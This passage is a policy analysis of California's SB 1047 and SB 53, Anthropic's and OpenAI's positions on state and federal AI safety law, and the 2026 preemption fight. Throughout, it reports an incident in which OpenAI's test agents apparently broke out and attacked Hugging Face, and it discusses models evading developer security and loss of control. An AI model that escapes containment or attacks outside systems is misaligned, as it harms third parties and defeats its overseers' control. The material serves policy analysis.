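SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, according to Inside Global Tech. That deadline might have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, and it went public the next day. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If any of that activity qualified as a safety incident, the state could have received a warning weeks before the attack.

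SB 1047's audits would probably have mattered more. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. They examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed its security failures. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had access to unredacted records and been required to assess the company's internal controls. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have allowed work on compulsory audits to begin. Annual audits might still have missed a flaw in one test environment, and the first audit could have come after July.

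One of the bill's strictest rules, a ban on using or releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, would not have helped because it did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". Anthropic had asked lawmakers to clarify that outside testing of untested models was allowed, since nobody can measure a model's dangers without running it. But a badly contained test might not have counted as reasonable, and developers also had a general duty to take reasonable care against critical harms. If a court had found that OpenAI broke that duty and so caused property damage or theft, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the model's computing cost.

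### Complaints, investigations and a lawsuit

An early accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the plan therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

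The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a plan that the company wrote itself. If a sentence is vague, the company can argue about what it promised, and it can publish a new version that resolves the ambiguity in its own favour. Only the Attorney General can ask a court to impose SB 53's penalties, so a watchdog that disagrees with the company's reading can do little except complain.

Attorney General Rob Bonta became much more active after the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in September and told TheWrap that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Around 1 October he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. It named two new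 laws on chatbots and toys that the department was ready to enforce, but did not mention SB 53.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, and that attorneys general from 15 states wanted information from OpenAI.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that the Hugging Face hack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

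Press accounts of the lawsuit mention claims under older public nuisance and unfair competition laws, but none under SB 53. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful business practices, so Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 in his case.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes. The order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, and 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

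The case gives some support to Anthropic's 2024 argument that existing law covers careless AI developers. It also shows the drawback of acting only after harm occurs, because the state went to court four months after the attack and may wait much longer for a ruling.

### Calls to strengthen the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models evading a developer's internal security. Its definition of a serious incident closely matches what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. In the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring but not for a broader duty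 to report to the state.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. OpenAI had concerns about SB 53, but it was not on the Senate's list of formal opponents in September 2025. OpenAI has therefore changed its position, but by less than the headlines suggest.

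Newsom's office defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as a critical safety incident. Newsom did order research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and sign two more bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

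In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53 and predicted that compulsory audits might return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported. By September, he and the lawmakers behind similar state laws, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, were urging AI companies to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development and let outsiders verify it. The three lawmakers said AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

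Anthropic's best-known proposals that summer were Amodei's calls for compulsory tests before release, outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown. These were not amendments to SB 53, and they went well beyond both that law and what Anthropic was willing to accept from California in 2024. Tests before release would not have been enough to prevent the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. Outside evaluators would have had a better chance of noticing the warning signs at OpenAI in May.

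One improvement Anthropic requested in 2025 was giving regulators the power to update the rules. A broad version of that power would have let the state widen the definition of a critical safety incident after July without a new bill, though none of Anthropic's requests concerned the definition itself.

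## Anthropic on state and federal AI law since SB 53

After SB 53 took effect, the argument over AI safety law moved to other states and to Congress. In 2026 Anthropic asked for stricter rules than it had accepted from California, and it opposed a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits. But it also drafted a federal bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. The draft leaked in October, and it was weaker than what the company had publicly called for four months earlier.

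### A liability shield in Illinois

Democratic State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill would free frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause about $1 billion or more in property damage. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, and would lose the protection only if it caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". The protection would apply even if a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

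OpenAI backed the bill in April. Anthropic came out against it the same month, as Wired first reported. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology.

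SB 3444 is nearly the opposite of what Anthropic proposed in 2024. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, so that a poor plan could cost the developer money. Under SB 3444, publishing a plan would help the developer avoid paying, and the bill has no way to enforce the plan. Weil, who had argued for making liability the centre of AI policy, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said a company's state of mind is not usually a legal consideration when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI.

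The shield could also reduce a developer's liability once damage passed the threshold. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage could owe all of it, but if the damage came to $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing unless someone proved it had been reckless. For a merely careless developer, SB 3444 would remove even the weak incentive that liability provided in the hypothetical $50 billion catastrophe.

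Anthropic would have gained as much from the shield as OpenAI, so its opposition is evidence against the view that it takes positions to protect itself. But it had fairly little to lose by opposing the bill, because experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass and the two companies were already feuding in public. Anthropic was also not asking for any new liability for catastrophes. It supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

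The 2024 liability rule has not returned. Since then, Anthropic has defended the liability that existing law imposes, a position that is consistent with its earlier argument but less demanding.

### Outside checks

In August 2024, Amodei's first worry about the amended SB 1047 was that the state might use its rules for auditors to bring back prescriptive standards. Less than two years later, Anthropic endorsed compulsory audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly backed an Illinois audit mandate before the legislature passed it in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it into law on 6 July, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

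A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, presumably because Anthropic liked it more than they did. Anthropic's endorsement of the Illinois law is weaker evidence of its position, since OpenAI endorsed that law too.

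Amodei explained the change in an essay, *Policy on AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 so that the public and scientists could see the risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could later use the evidence to write precise rules. Now "the risks are clearly here", and he wanted binding regulation like that for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. In August 2024 he had told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He changed his position about 22 months later, close to the early end of that estimate.

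A companion statement, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is less consistent with the company's earlier position. It says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient", which implies that it once was, but Amodei told Newsom in 2024 that it was insufficient.

Anthropic (2026) published its detailed proposals in June as the Advanced AI Framework. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Each would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

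SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer was complying with the bill, whereas the framework's evaluators would assess the danger themselves. They would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating where they disagreed with the developer. A government agency could then act on their findings. The framework leaves open how much power the agency should have, but its options include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

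| Subject | Anthropic's requests in July 2024 | Its framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | No request | Compulsory |
| State action before harm | Over missing or broken plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Also over poor evaluations and significant catastrophic risks |
| Whistleblowers | Direct employees, reporting lies or breaches of the plan | Employees and contractors, who could also report serious risks to public safety |
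| Penalties | No new amounts | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Liability for a poor plan | Shared liability after a catastrophe | No new rule |

Anthropic dropped the position on whistleblowers from its 2024 letter, which was the hardest part of the letter to defend. Penalties that grow with revenue would also fix a weakness in SB 53, which caps penalties at a flat $1 million.

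Anthropic's framework improved less on SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. It dropped the condition that the theft of a model's weights must lead to death or injury, but kept that condition for loss of control. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It was unclear whether the attack had to be reported under SB 53, and it would have been just as unclear under Anthropic's definition.

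### What Anthropic had said about preemption

Anthropic's record is hardest to defend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The company had long preferred federal rules. In June 2025, Amodei called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it still thought frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level" but did not want to wait for the federal government to act, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported.

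Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic restated its view on 10 June 2026, while President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Under Anthropic's framework, Congress should displace state law only through a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework, and only for the particular functions that regime takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and companies that obey the federal rules should not gain immunity from lawsuits under state law.

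Anthropic ended that passage with a short rule: "Absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate."

### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching its own bill on Capitol Hill, and Anthropic confirmed the report. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

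The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the federal Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

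In exchange, the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. State laws on child safety and civil rights would stay in force. Most of SB 53 falls within the three areas the bill would override.

| Part of SB 53 | Likely effect of the draft | What would replace it |
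|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Displaced | Federal safety plans |
| Transparency reports on new models | Displaced | Federal reports on new models |
| Incident reports to California | Displaced | Reports to the Commerce Department, including when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Probably displaced | Review by independent evaluators, and a court's power to halt internal use |
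| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Federal protection would be added |

The new duty to report break-outs is better than anything in SB 53, and it would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. The evaluators would also be an improvement, because SB 53 has no outside checks. Illinois has them under an audit law that Anthropic had endorsed a few months before, but the draft would have displaced that law.

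### When the government could block a model

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order, and no other federal department or official could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

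Mother Jones objected that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the list of dangers left out AI-powered fraud. Those are reasonable complaints about a general AI law, but the bill concerns catastrophes.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone release a virus in the coming year, and that the virus would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the figure in the bill, but a judge could still find that the harm was not imminent and leave the model on sale.

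Nathan Calvin of Encode found further obstacles in the text. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why nothing short of blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to that judgement. The bill would also require the court to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model alone.

The June framework had offered lawmakers a much lower threshold for government action. Under one of its options, an agency could seek a ban on new releases if a developer had simply failed to complete a proper evaluation. The October version returns most of the way to Anthropic's 2024 position, when its letter accepted that the state could act before harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was "imminent".

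### The reaction

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's promotion of the bill "unacceptable". He thought the company was using its last chance with a Republican Congress to get rid of important state laws, and was giving up enforcement in return for some transparency. Anthropic seemed to him to fear rules being used against itself more than it feared a government unable to use them against anyone. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan described the bill as "astonishingly bad".

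Calvin said he was "viscerally angry" while reading the bill. He granted that parts were sensible, but thought passing it would leave people less protected than existing law does. His main reason was a clause that seemed to stop states from enforcing any law or court order that suspended a model's development or use. Only the federal government could then stop a model, and only if it met the bill's high standard for doing so.

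Eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards, thezvi reported. The clause could have blocked such an order. Calvin's point about emergency powers is well supported. His overall verdict is harder to assess, because the draft would also have required outside evaluators nationwide, which most states do not.

Alex Bores, the New York lawmaker behind that state's AI safety law, argued that by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not have preempted anything. Anthropic's framework allowed preemption only in exchange for a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft was weaker than the framework, and in some places weaker than existing state laws. Bores's argument seems right, although the three areas the draft would take over do match the ones Anthropic named in June.

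Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying no other frontier company had done as much. He liked that auditors would work with a developer continuously, and that they would have better access to information than under the main rival bill. But he thought the draft gave the government much less power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. He also found it "kind of wild" that the evaluators would not need a government licence. Without licences, he argued, they would compete to sell companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

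Anthropic had itself warned against "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested standards, ratings, random assignment and perhaps licensing to prevent it. The draft seems to have included none of these safeguards and only called for evaluators to register. Amodei may have dropped his objection to audits but kept his 2024 fear of government control over auditors, although this is a guess about motive.

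In Anthropic's defence, Bullock also suggested that someone who takes the risks seriously might still limit these powers if they expected a president to abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. Export controls had also forced it to suspend access to two models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

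### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days in a statement that thezvi quoted at length. He said congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, that Anthropic had given the draft to only a few of them, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted.

He said Anthropic still favoured a "scalpel-like" approach to preemption and would rewrite the text to match the framework better. The new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. It would also preserve state common law on liability and state laws on whistleblowers and children. He added that some members of Congress were deeply reluctant to pass a law that did not also limit state or federal regulation, and that Anthropic had to address their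 concerns reasonably to move the debate forward. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic told lawmakers the original wording was "not precise enough".

Cimino's assurance about liability means the draft did not copy the Illinois shield, so victims of a catastrophe could still sue for negligence. But a lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, and Calvin's complaint was about orders that might prevent it.

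Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying that Anthropic had taken them directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. The figures do come from SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks that a company must describe, plan for and report. SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model, so California never decided that a danger must be this large before a court can intervene. A high threshold for reporting spares companies some paperwork, but a high threshold for an emergency order can leave a dangerous model running.

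Cimino compared the blocking power to workplace safety law, under which the government asks a court to act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz replied that the government can then get a temporary order before the employer has been heard, and that frontier AI needs at least that much because some mistakes could be permanent. Cimino conceded that the bar for using the power should not be so high that nobody ever used it.

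He also said the power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the draft might not have prevented a repeat of the June suspension, which makes Bullock's defence of the high bar less convincing.

### The FRONTIER Act and a federal floor

Critics kept comparing Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

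The two representatives had published a much broader bipartisan discussion draft in June. It would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted 30 days could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Anthropic's draft, four months later, left out licensed auditors. LawAI, Bullock's institute, opposed passing the June text but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

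Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the same three areas as in Anthropic's draft. The word "new" suggests that existing laws such as SB 53 might remain in force. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's draft as applying to both existing and future state laws.

Mowshowitz had also argued that there was no need to accept such a bargain in October, because Democrats were about to gain seats. They won both houses in November. On the 19th, Trahan released an outline that replaced the bar on state laws with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a state could still require a report within 72 hours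 but could not allow 30 days. Some laws would be harder to compare. If a state set a shorter deadline but counted fewer events as incidents, somebody would have to decide whether its law was stricter.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

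Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues mention a response from Anthropic. A federal floor would fit Anthropic's June position that states should keep their powers unless Congress passes a strong law. It would fit less well with Cimino's view that disclosure and incident reporting should have common national standards, because states could add their own requirements.

The election result makes the October draft look like a bad deal, but a stronger bill still faces political obstacles. Trump wants federal law to replace state rules, and Democrats, with about 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A bill with a floor might therefore pass the House and still never become law. Industry also still wants one harmonised national approach. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued for it again at a debate in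 Washington on 1 December, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called a three-year freeze on state laws "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### How the three readings fare

This offers little support for the view that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture. Its framework places no requirements on a company that neither earns $500 million a year from AI nor spends $1 billion a year on research. The framework would cover a very well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which SB 53 mostly exempts, but such a laboratory can afford an evaluator. A company trying to burden its rivals would also have wanted strict licensing in the October draft.

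One request in the framework would protect Anthropic's business from imitators. Developers would watch for "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and report them to the government and to each other. The request also has a safety rationale, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

The case for reading Anthropic's positions as self-protection is stronger than it was in 2025. The October draft set a high bar for stopping Anthropic's models, let Anthropic choose and pay an evaluator who needed no licence, and removed state rules that bound the company. Fear of a hostile president could explain the high bar, but not why California should lose the power to demand incident reports. However, Anthropic also opposed the Illinois shield, supported audits, and included a clause in its own draft that would let a court halt a model's internal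 use, all of which a company that wanted only to be left alone would have avoided.

The consistent-stance reading fits Anthropic's record on liability and outside checks, where the company became stricter roughly when Amodei had said it might. It fits the record on preemption less well. In 2024, critics claimed that Anthropic was less friendly to regulation in private than in public, but they had no documents to prove it. The October draft does not show that they were right about 2024, and Anthropic has promised to revise it, but it does document Anthropic privately proposing that Congress take over the states' powers in exchange for less than the company asked for in public.
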